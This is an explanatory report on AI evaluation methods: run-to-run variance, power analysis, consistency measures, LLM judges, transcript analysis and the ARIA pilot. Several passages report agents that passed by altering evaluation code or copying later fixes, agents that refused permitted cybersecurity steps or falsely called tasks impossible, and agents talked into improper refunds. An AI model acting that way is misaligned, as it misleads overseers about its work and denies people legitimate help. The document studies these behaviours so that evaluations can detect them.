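B is the between-item variance. Some items are harder than others, so a different selection of n items would have given a different score. R is the run-wide variance, which comes from anything that raises or lowers scores across a whole run, such as a tool that was down all night. W is the within-item variance, which comes from the system succeeding at an item on one attempt and possibly failing on the next.

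More runs reduce the second and third terms but not the first, because K does not appear in it. Ten nights of the employer's test would produce 5,000 comparisons, but all from the same 500 pairs of CVs. If those pairs are unusually easy to rank fairly, the average over ten nights will be just as misleading as the result from one. Similarly, adding items does not reduce the error from a fault that affects the whole run.

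Variance components can also help explain why two agents scored differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that rankings of agents depend on the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty levels, the judge and other parts of the evaluation's design. An evaluator who separates these components can check whether one agent is better in general or merely suits the tasks in the test.

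Zhou and colleagues used the formula without its run-wide term to calculate how much repetition could narrow the confidence interval on their programming problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed it by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Repetition would help more at a higher temperature, or on a test with many items that a model gets right about half the time.

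### These items, or items like them?

Whether the between-item variance matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on the particular items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar items that could have been in the benchmark.

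If the employer only wants to know how the system ranks these 500 pairs of CVs, the items are fixed and the first term in the formula drops out. Buyers and regulators usually want to know how the system would rank other CVs of the same kind, so the term stays and the uncertainty is larger. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence is too weak to tell whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

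A common mistake is to count every attempt as an independent result, for example by running 99 problems five times and calculating a margin of error as if there had been 495 different problems. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, this made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99. When they calculated the intervals for new problems properly, they could not tell apart the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16.

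Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method well established in other fields. In a simple version, the chance that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's overall ability and the question's difficulty. The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which keeps its predictions between 0 and 100%. It treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates how widely they vary, so an evaluator can draw conclusions about similar questions that were not on the test.

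They tried it on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages, but the intervals were often narrower. However, the evaluator has to make more assumptions, and only some of them can be checked against the data.

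The method can also show where the variation in scores comes from. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consisted of word problems about tables of data, and the other involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. Models were more likely on the logic task to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Results for each table question were more consistent, but some of those questions were much harder than others. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating runs of the logic task.

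However, no statistical model can make a benchmark representative. The calculation assumes that the items resemble a random sample from the population of interest, but the employer's CVs do not, because none of them includes a career break.

### How many runs are enough?

The figures from the tool-calling audit can show how to plan a comparison. Imagine that a buyer wants to compare two agents on the same 95 tasks and treats the tasks as fixed. Assume that each agent's score has a standard deviation of 5.4 points per run, that the runs are independent, and that each agent completes K of them. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

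5.4 × √(2/K)

With a single run of each agent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 7.6 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 15 points either way, so one agent could score 12 points higher than the other by luck alone.

To bring the margin down to 5 points, the buyer needs

K = 2 × (1.96 × 5.4 / 5)² ≈ 9 runs of each agent.

But nine runs would not reliably detect a real difference of 5 points. Because of the remaining noise, the measured difference would come out below 5 about half the time, and the buyer would then have to call the result inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the buyer needs

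K = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 5.4 / 5)² ≈ 18.3,

which means 19 runs of each agent. That is 3,610 attempts at tasks in all. The required number of runs quadruples each time the difference of interest halves, so detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take more than 70 runs each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before starting.

It may be more efficient to make the measurement less noisy. If a fixed list of key points and a better judge halved the standard deviation to 2.7 points, five runs of each agent would be enough for the same 80% chance.

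If the buyer wants to know how the agents would do on other tasks of the same kind, the number of tasks limits how precise the answer can be. In the programming study, differences between problems accounted for about three quarters of the variation in individual results for the median model. If the same were true of these 95 tasks, the margin of error on one agent's success rate would be about 8 percentage points either way, even after unlimited runs. To halve it, the buyer would need about 380 tasks. A comparison of two agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because a task that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between them.

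### Is the measurement unstable, or is the system inconsistent?

Variation between runs can be a fault in the evaluation or an important fact about the system. If a judge passes an answer on one run and fails the same answer on the next, the evaluator should fix the judge or average out its errors. But averaging would hide the inconsistency that customers experience when a customer service agent refunds the right amount one day and the wrong amount the next.

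Suppose two agents each succeed at half of their attempts. The first always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this difference matters because people can work around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not unpredictable failures. For example, the owner of the first agent could send the tasks it fails to a person.

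Rabanser and colleagues, who include the researchers behind that comment, measure this as outcome consistency. For each task, they take p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and calculate (2p − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds exactly half the time scores 0. The first agent in the example would have a consistency of 1 and the second would be close to 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

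This measure also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, as in this study, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, because it will rarely split its attempts evenly. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

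The researchers also combined measures of consistency, robustness and how well an agent could predict its own success into an overall reliability score. This score improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose substantially. The result may not hold for agents in general, because it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, but it is a good reason not to infer consistency from accuracy.

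Faulty tests can make a system look unreliable when it isn't. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, and an earlier review had found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those 24 tasks, the agents' confidence in their own work matched the results much better, apparently because some agents had been right to be confident in answers that the answer key wrongly rejected. But the agents' consistency did not reliably improve, so the errors do not explain why their results varied.

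*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, tests consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models with similar single-try scores can differ widely on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure.

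Part of the drop occurs because even rare errors add up over 16 answers. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions that they repeatedly got wrong. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on every run and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

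To check that the inconsistency came from the models, the researchers used the same judge at temperature zero throughout. Most questions also had short, objective answers. A second language model reviewed the answers marked wrong and rated only about 3% as possibly correct. Faults in the harness affected 5 of 58,752 attempts.

Blocked answers are harder to classify, because a refusal is certainly a failure for a user who needs an answer but is missing data for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can count mugs. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of these harmless questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a failure. If they had counted refusals and answers cut off by the length limit as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the strict measure instead of 63.0%.

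The scores don't show how often these models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Volunteers correctly answered 91% of the questions they saw, but this figure isn't comparable to the models' scores because they saw only one question from each family and tried it once.

### What to fix, log and version

An evaluator should fix as much as possible before the first run, and keep a record of whatever can still change.

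| Part of the evaluation | Fix before the first run | Log or version |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The set of items, and whether the claim is about these items or similar ones | A version number and every corrected answer |
| Prompts | The exact wording, or a planned set of paraphrases | The full text sent on each attempt |
| Model | Provider, release, temperature, reasoning effort, length and time limits | The date of each request, the model name the provider returns, refusals and cut-off answers |
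| Agent's surroundings | Scaffold, tools and starting state | Every action, tool response and error |
| Scoring | The criteria, the judge and its settings | Every verdict, with the criteria behind it |
| Analysis | Number of runs, and rules for duplicates, failed requests and tolerances | The code, and any change made after seeing results |

Evaluators can easily overlook reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 91.7% of questions correctly on a single try at its highest setting and 79.3% at a low one. Two laboratories that both reported a result for "Claude Sonnet 5.5" could differ by 12 points just because they used different settings.

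Software can do much of the record-keeping. Harness Lab, which Vaghasiya and colleagues built for their audit, stores the version of the benchmark's code, data and settings along with the raw output of every run. It can find the first step at which two runs of the same task differ. It can also repeat only the tasks that failed. This saves money after a network fault, but it needs a strict rule, because repeating failures and never successes can only raise the score.

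A pilot is the best guide to how many runs the full evaluation needs. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with two or three runs, which is enough to estimate roughly how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from repeated attempts. The evaluator can then decide whether to use the rest of the budget for more runs or more items. A pilot that small cannot estimate the run-wide variance precisely, so an evaluator who suspects that whole runs differ needs more runs, preferably on different days.

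Raw outputs are worth keeping after the scores are final, because an evaluator can score the same attempts several times to find out how much of the variation comes from the judge. Sarkar recommends treating saved outputs as the main product of an evaluation and dating every ranking, because the outputs outlast the models.

As a further safeguard, an evaluator can store a copy of a model with downloadable weights and retest it later. If the stored model's score shifts by more than its usual run-to-run variation, the cause must be the harness, the tools, the hardware or the judge. The evaluator should find that cause before attributing a change in any other model's score to the model itself.

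## How much of an evaluation can be automated?

The employer's script submits 500 pairs of CVs overnight and tabulates the rankings without anyone watching. But someone at the company chose to test names, wrote the CVs, and will have to decide how large a gap in rank is tolerable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls an evaluation automated when nobody directly judges whether each answer is correct, but this definition covers only the scoring, which is one stage of the work.

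### What software does at each stage

| Stage | What software can do today | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Offer a library of ready-made benchmarks | Define the construct and decide which uses and harms matter |
| Writing test items | Generate, translate and vary items | Check that the items make sense and have defensible answers |
| Running them | Send items, play the part of a user, simulate tools, keep logs | Set up the environment and investigate faults |
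| Scoring | Compare answers with a key, run checks, apply a rubric | Write the rubric and label a sample to check the scores |
| Reading transcripts | Flag refusals, cheating and tool errors | Decide what to look for and confirm what the software flags |
| Judging acceptability | Compare a score with a threshold | Set the threshold and answer for the decision |

Running the items is the most fully automated stage, and language models now fill roles in it that once needed people. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, one model plays the customer. The agent under evaluation has to talk to this customer, look things up in a database and follow the airline's policy, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

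*DR-Arena* (2026), a framework for testing agents that do research online, automates more of the evaluation. An automated examiner sets the tasks, writes the checkpoints for marking them, and declares a win, a loss or a tie. The evaluation can therefore contain errors before any agent answers. If the examiner made up the fact behind a checkpoint, an agent that gets the fact right will lose marks. The researchers had two computer science students check whether the web sources supported the checkpoints and say whether they agreed with the verdicts.

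Evaluators sometimes automate less than they could. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the international network's joint test of agents. Some of the source datasets used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, but the institutes wrote the tools by hand because a simulated tool can respond differently each time and they wanted to compare agents across nine languages. They also had native speakers check the translations.

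### The test oracle problem

Software testers call the means of deciding whether an output is correct or acceptable a "test oracle". A calculator is easy to test because arithmetic gives the correct answer. A system that ranks CVs is harder to test because nobody knows the correct order of 200 applicants, and two experienced recruiters would probably rank them differently. A script can submit the CVs automatically, but it cannot score the results without some way to recognise a bad ranking.

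The simplest oracle is a reference answer, which works well when a question has one short right answer. Programmatic checks can handle tasks with many acceptable solutions. For example, the harness can check a bug fix by running the program to see whether the bug is gone, without comparing the code to a reference solution.

Such checks can score an agent too low or too high. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases of both. A scoring bug led the evaluator METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, while other agents got undeserved passes by copying a fix from the project's later history or altering the evaluation code to report success. Even a solution that passes without cheating may not be good enough to use. The software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, because they also care whether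 code is readable and easy to maintain.

Ahuja and colleagues recommend two techniques that don't require an exact answer for each input. One is differential testing, in which the evaluator gives several systems the same input and looks for disagreement. If two CV rankers place an applicant near the top and a third places her 150th, someone should investigate the difference. DeepXplore, an early use of differential testing on neural networks, also generated inputs that were likely to make systems disagree.

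Disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, however, and the one that differs from the others may be the only one that is right. Systems can also agree because they share the same error. If all three vendors trained their rankers on similar hiring records, all three may mark down applicants with career breaks, and the test won't detect it.

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The evaluator changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, adding relevant keywords to a résumé should improve its position in a résumé ranker's output, although nobody can say exactly what the correct position is.

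Suppose a job advert asks for experience with SQL, a database language, and the system ranks one applicant 40th out of 200. The evaluator adds "SQL" to her list of skills, leaves the other 199 CVs alone and submits the batch again. If r(x) is the rank of CV x, with 1 at the top, and x⁺ is the same CV with one more relevant keyword, the ranker should satisfy

r(x⁺) ≤ r(x).

The ranker passes if the CV moves from 40th to 31st, but a fall to 55th exposes a fault, even though nobody knows whether 40th was right. The evaluator can repeat this with 500 CVs and ten keywords to get 5,000 tests without any human labels. If the ranker's output varies from run to run, a small fall may be noise, so the evaluator should compare it with the usual variation.

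The condition allows the rank to stay the same because an applicant in first place cannot rise. However, this means a program that sorted CVs alphabetically would always pass. The evaluator can therefore also require the average rank over many CVs to improve. But a ranker that simply counted keywords would meet both conditions, and applicants could then rise by padding their CVs.

The employer's original test was already metamorphic, because it changed the name and required that the rank stay the same. A test for career breaks could work the same way, by adding a two-year gap and requiring that the rank not fall. But recruiters might object that recent experience matters for the job. People have to settle this disagreement and decide which relation is right before a machine can check it any number of times.

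### Language models as judges

Many outputs, such as a reply to an angry customer, have no answer key and no obvious relation to test. Evaluators increasingly give these to an LLM judge, a language model that scores each output against a rubric of written criteria.

The joint exercise shows why a rubric has to be specific. When a user asked an agent to find a fake passport, the agent passed if it refused outright. But when the user's request was harmless and the agent came across a malicious instruction in a file, it passed if it ignored the instruction and failed if it refused the user's task. A judge told only to reward "safe behaviour" might have passed both refusals.

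Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), METR and several other organisations, give advice on using a model as a judge in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. The evaluator should define every grade, include examples that do and don't qualify, and ask the judge to explain its reasoning before grading. The judge should also cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report content that isn't there. Some judges have started doing the task themselves instead of marking it, and others have refused to assess the material. Models respond differently to the same rubric, so the evaluator has to validate the whole set-up again after changing the judge.

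Validating the judge means comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample, preferably one that wasn't used to refine the rubric. For a subjective quality such as tone, several people should label each output, because they will often disagree.

Ideally, human raters should not know what the judge decided. In the joint exercise, the annotators could consult the verdicts of the two LLM judges. This may have saved time, but it may also have drawn the annotators towards the judges' view, which would make the measured disagreement too low. The two students who reviewed *DR-Arena*'s verdicts could also see the examiner's logs.

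LLM judges also have known biases. They can rate longer answers higher, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect the verdict. They sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to measure these biases on their own data, because the biases vary between datasets.

### Correcting a judge's score

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. Two quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate includes the good answers that it rightly passes and the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

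observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true pass rate is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The raw score is nearly right because the judge's errors almost cancel out. Of every 1,000 answers, it wrongly fails about 71 and wrongly passes about 57.

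Suppose the same judge also passes 70% of a second system's answers. This system gives short answers and the judge is biased toward long ones, so the judge's sensitivity is only 0.8. The second system's true pass rate is then 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%, which is 12 percentage points higher than the first system's despite the equal score. If the judge had passed only 68% of the second system's answers, the true rate would still be 80%, and a ranking by raw scores would put the two systems in the wrong order. The evaluator therefore has to check the judge again for each kind of system.

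A single figure for agreement with people is also not enough to establish the true pass rate. The joint exercise used a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a judge and the human annotators disagreed about pass or fail. If that rate is 10%, the judge may have wrongly passed 10% of the answers, wrongly failed 10%, or done some of each, so the true pass rate could be up to 10 percentage points above or below the observed one.

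The correction makes the score less precise. Suppose the judge in the first example scores 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The raw score has a 95% margin of error of just under 3 points either way. The corrected score has a margin of about 8 points, because the estimates of the judge's error rates are also uncertain. If the judge scored 10,000 answers instead, the margin would fall only to about 7 points, while quadrupling the human labels would reduce it to about 5. Past a certain point, more machine scores add little precision, and the evaluator needs more human labels.

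The network also suggests a related method, prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's average error on a sample that people have labelled and subtracts that error from the judge's average score on the full set. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so neither can resolve disagreement among people about the standard.

### Software that reads transcripts

A score shows whether an agent succeeded but not how. To find out how, evaluators read the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did. Transcripts can be very long. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or up to a billion in total.

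The scores were unexpectedly low, so the evaluators read a few transcripts and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed some refusals because models refuse in many ways. Finally, they had a language model read each transcript in full and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

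On 400 samples, this scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 at detecting refusals. F1 combines the share of flagged samples that are refusals with the share of refusals that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The scanner also chose the right category 99% of the time. But refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and the researcher who did the work also supplied the human labels, so other scanners may do much worse. Dubois and colleagues list how best to detect more abstract behaviour, such as evaluation awareness, as an open question.

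Despite the near-perfect score, the review showed that the definition of refusal was too narrow. Some agents had given up on a task by claiming it was impossible, and the researchers had to widen the definition to include this. An accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy measures only how well the scanner applies the definition it has.

Evaluators use similar tools for other purposes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. UK AISI scans for agents that try to use unavailable tools, which may mean the test environment is missing something the agent needs.

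Transcripts can also expose errors in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues looked for airline tasks in τ-bench that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often. They gave two language models the transcripts and reference answers for these tasks, but not the original verdicts, and asked whether each result should have counted as correct. Then they checked every case by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

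Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was inevitable, because the search began with tasks that agents failed. The finding therefore depends on the manual checks, but another team had independently found many of the same faults.

Kirgis and colleagues then used a language model to find cases in which a pushy customer had talked an agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two had similar benchmark scores. An airline would have had no reason to prefer either model based on the scores alone.

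Someone also has to evaluate the model that reads the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader, because spotting a specified behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The refusal scanner supports this for one simple behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues also note that the amount of checking needed depends on the purpose. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent ever deleted a database, a person can review the few cases the scanner flags, and the main concern is the cases it missed. If the evaluator wants to know how much a behaviour lowers the success rate, false positives and missed cases both distort the estimate.

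### Which of the seven requirements can software measure?

Ahuja and colleagues asked how many of the expert group's seven requirements could be assessed mostly automatically. Technical robustness comes closest. Software can measure only some parts of each of the other six.

| Requirement | Software can measure | Documents or interviews can show | Only use by people can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Whether the stop function works | Who may intervene and what training they had | Whether operators notice errors and step in |
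| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, and resistance to altered or hostile inputs | Whether there is a fallback plan | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
| Privacy and data governance | Risk of re-identifying people in a dataset | Consent and rules on access | What users reveal without meaning to |
| Transparency | How stable the system's explanations are | How developers chose the data and the model | Whether people understand the explanations |
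| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Gaps in outcomes or error rates between groups | Why the organisation chose a metric and whom it consulted | Whether people with disabilities can use the system |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use | Whether the organisation consulted its workers | Effects on jobs, health and habits |
| Accountability | Whether logs and version histories are complete | Who answers for mistakes | Whether people who were harmed obtain redress |

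Fairness has the most developed metrics. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications and found many ways to measure fairness between groups and between individuals. It found less research on the other six requirements and little agreement on what to score for transparency. Even within fairness, inclusive design had no established metric, and stakeholder participation was assessed mainly by asking questions about it.

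Software can calculate many metrics, but a person still has to choose between them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the system shortlists exactly those 80 people. If fairness means equal shortlisting rates, there is a gap of 20 percentage points. If it means that qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, there is no gap. The employer has to decide which measure matters and defend that choice.

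A certification scheme for AI systems shows how far automation can go in practice. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes the scheme, for which Forster, Schilling and colleagues worked with the certification company CertX to turn 38 standards, laws and guidance documents into objectives with specific ways to meet them. Some of these call for a technical test, others for a document or an established process. The team tracks everything in Jira, a program software developers use to manage tasks.

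The technical tests run in a separate pipeline. When a developer changes the model's code or data, the pipeline automatically retrains the model, tests it, and stores the results with a version number. An assessor can then trace each result to the model version that produced it. The team tried this on two image recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

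For the objectives that require a document, the software can only record that it exists. One of them asks for a comprehensive justification of the choice of performance metrics, and a knowledgeable person has to read it. The team found the evaluation of human oversight hard to automate because oversight depends on how people interact with the system and had no established metrics. The scheme now has 62 objectives for human oversight, more than for any other topic, but objectives for fairness and privacy had yet to be added. Forster and colleagues mention the lack of universally accepted fairness metrics as a difficulty. This is compatible with the survey's findings, since a field can have dozens of metrics and no agreement on which to use.

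### What scripted prompts miss: the ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests the same applications with and without people. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious risks. For example, an application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information.

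Each application went through three levels of testing. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* describes only the first, model testing, as automated. It used a fixed list of prompts, such as requests for a Fourth of July barbecue menu for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own plans and then filled in a questionnaire about how helpful and trustworthy they found it.

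Even at the automated level, people did the scoring. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues from the pilot, according to NIST (2025). One question was whether the application had broken a rule by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Of the 741 answers given before a calibration step, 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". If people can't tell whether an answer is acceptable, there is no correct label to check an LLM judge against.

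NIST published example risk scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Level of testing | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (fixed prompts) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The fixed prompts gave the lowest risk score of the three levels for the trip planner and the TV guide, but the highest for the meal planner. If the other levels are closer to real use, someone who ran only the automated level would have underestimated the risk of the first two applications and overestimated the risk of the third.

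These are only three examples, and the scores have no margins of error. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), who explain the scoring method in *Branching Out*, think the method is better for describing a system than for comparing systems until it can account for uncertainty.

Users and annotators did not always agree with each other either. In field testing, the meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on users' answers and 3.56 based on annotators' labels. For the TV guide, the users' answers gave the higher score, 5.00 against 3.58. An annotator may notice a mistake that a satisfied user missed, but only the user can report whether they trusted the application.

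Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal impacts nobody knew about in advance. A fixed list of prompts is unlikely to do so, because its author has to think of a problem before testing for it.

### Does automation favour what is easy to score?

The international network warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and the history of the certification scheme fits that warning. Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency, where technical tests were easier to automate, and added human oversight later. SWE-bench also fits, since its tests check whether code works but not whether it is easy to maintain.

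The network's own guidance is another example. It deals mainly with capability tests and excludes adversarial testing, studies of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. Covering automated tests first is sensible, because the network expects new evaluators to start with them. But evaluators are likely to run more of the kind of test they have clear instructions for.

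This does not prove that automation is the cause. Engineers may have started with reliability because they understood it best, and might have done so even if people had scored every test by hand. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what similar teams choose to measure with and without automated scoring.

LLM judges also weaken the pressure, because they let machines score much more. Kirgis and colleagues could measure how often agents gave in to pushy customers, which the benchmark's pass rate did not show. But a judge can produce a number for almost anything, including qualities that nobody has defined properly. An evaluator who would once have left accountability out of an automated test may now include a nearly meaningless score for it.

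As a remedy, the network proposes that designing an evaluation include an explicit step for deciding whether to automate. The employer could first list what it would check if staff time cost nothing: career breaks, how recruiters use the rankings, and whether rejected applicants can get a person to review the decision. It could then mark which checks the script covers and publish the whole list with the results.

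## How can one evaluation be run on many different systems?

The employer wrote its script for one ranking system. A rival vendor then offers a product that takes one CV at a time and returns a score from 0 to 100, and a manager asks whether a general chatbot could do the job for less. The employer could test all three systems on the same 500 pairs of CVs, but its script works only with the first. If it rewrites the whole script for each new system, it may change the test by accident.

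### Separating the test from the connection

Software engineers avoid this by dividing a program into parts that they can change independently. An evaluation has five such parts.

| Part | In the CV example | When a new system arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The 500 pairs of CVs | Stay the same |
| Connection | Code that sends CVs to the product and turns its reply into ranks | Someone writes a new one |
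| Environment | The files, tools and services the system can use during the test | Stays the same unless the system needs something extra |
| Scorer | The rule that turns ranks into a gap between men and women | Stays the same |
| Report | Results, versions and settings in a fixed layout | Gains an entry |

Engineers call the connecting code an adapter. For the product that scores CVs one at a time, the adapter submits each CV, collects the scores and sorts the CVs by score. For the chatbot, it puts the CVs into a prompt, asks for an ordered list and extracts that list from the reply. In both cases the scorer receives a list of ranks and works the same way regardless of where the list came from.

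The adapter's author makes decisions that can affect the result. If the scoring product gives thirty applicants a 70, the adapter has to break the tie. Breaking it alphabetically by first name could create a gap between men and women that the product did not cause. If the chatbot leaves three applicants off its list, the adapter could rank them last, ask again or record a failure. The published protocol should include these rules along with the prompts.

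A common format saves more work as the number of systems and tests grows. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents one pair at a time can take *m* × *n* connections, while a common format needs *m* + *n*. By May 2026 their software supported more than 80 benchmarks and 22 agents. For 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, a common format would need 102 connections instead of 1,760.

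Each task in the shared format has an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. To add a benchmark, a contributor rewrites its tasks in this format, rebuilds the environment, connects the scoring code and checks that the reference solutions pass. The contributor then runs the same agent and model on the original and adapted versions, normally three times each, and compares the averages. Adapting one benchmark can still take a lot of work: reviewers wrote more than 10,000 comments on the adapters, over a hundred per benchmark.

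Faults in an adapter are easy to mistake for faults in the systems being evaluated. In four tasks from the benchmark GAIA2, the adapter never triggered the events that the scoring code was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time whatever it did. The scores alone made the tasks look very hard. Human reviewers found the problem while checking the most difficult tasks.

Three runs on each side will also miss smaller faults when a benchmark is noisy. The tool-calling test that Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated 23 times had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. At that noise level, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two three-run averages is almost 9 points, so an adapter that lowered every score by 5 points would usually pass.

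Keeping the environment separate also makes it harder for an agent to pass a test by altering its own workspace. *AgentCompass* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a harness that can score an agent's work in a fresh environment. After an agent fixes a bug, for example, the harness applies the fix to a clean copy of the software and runs the tests there.

### Platforms for vendors, testers and auditors

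When several organisations take part in an assessment, they also need to agree on where it runs and who sees what. Pintz, Becker and Mock (2024), at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, designed a platform for this situation in *PARMA*. They derived its technical requirements from the ways model providers, developers of assessment tools and auditors might collaborate. The platform has to accept different models and datasets, let people add metrics and tools for particular risks, and run tests automatically and reproducibly.

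In a 2025 follow-up, Pintz and colleagues set out a pattern for building tests as separate modules. The test code and the system under test each have their own software environment, so a vendor doesn't have to rebuild its product around the tester's software. They tried the pattern on object detectors, which find things such as cars in images, and published the prototype. The prototype covers one kind of test on one kind of system. This shows that the design is workable but gives little evidence about requirements such as fairness or oversight.

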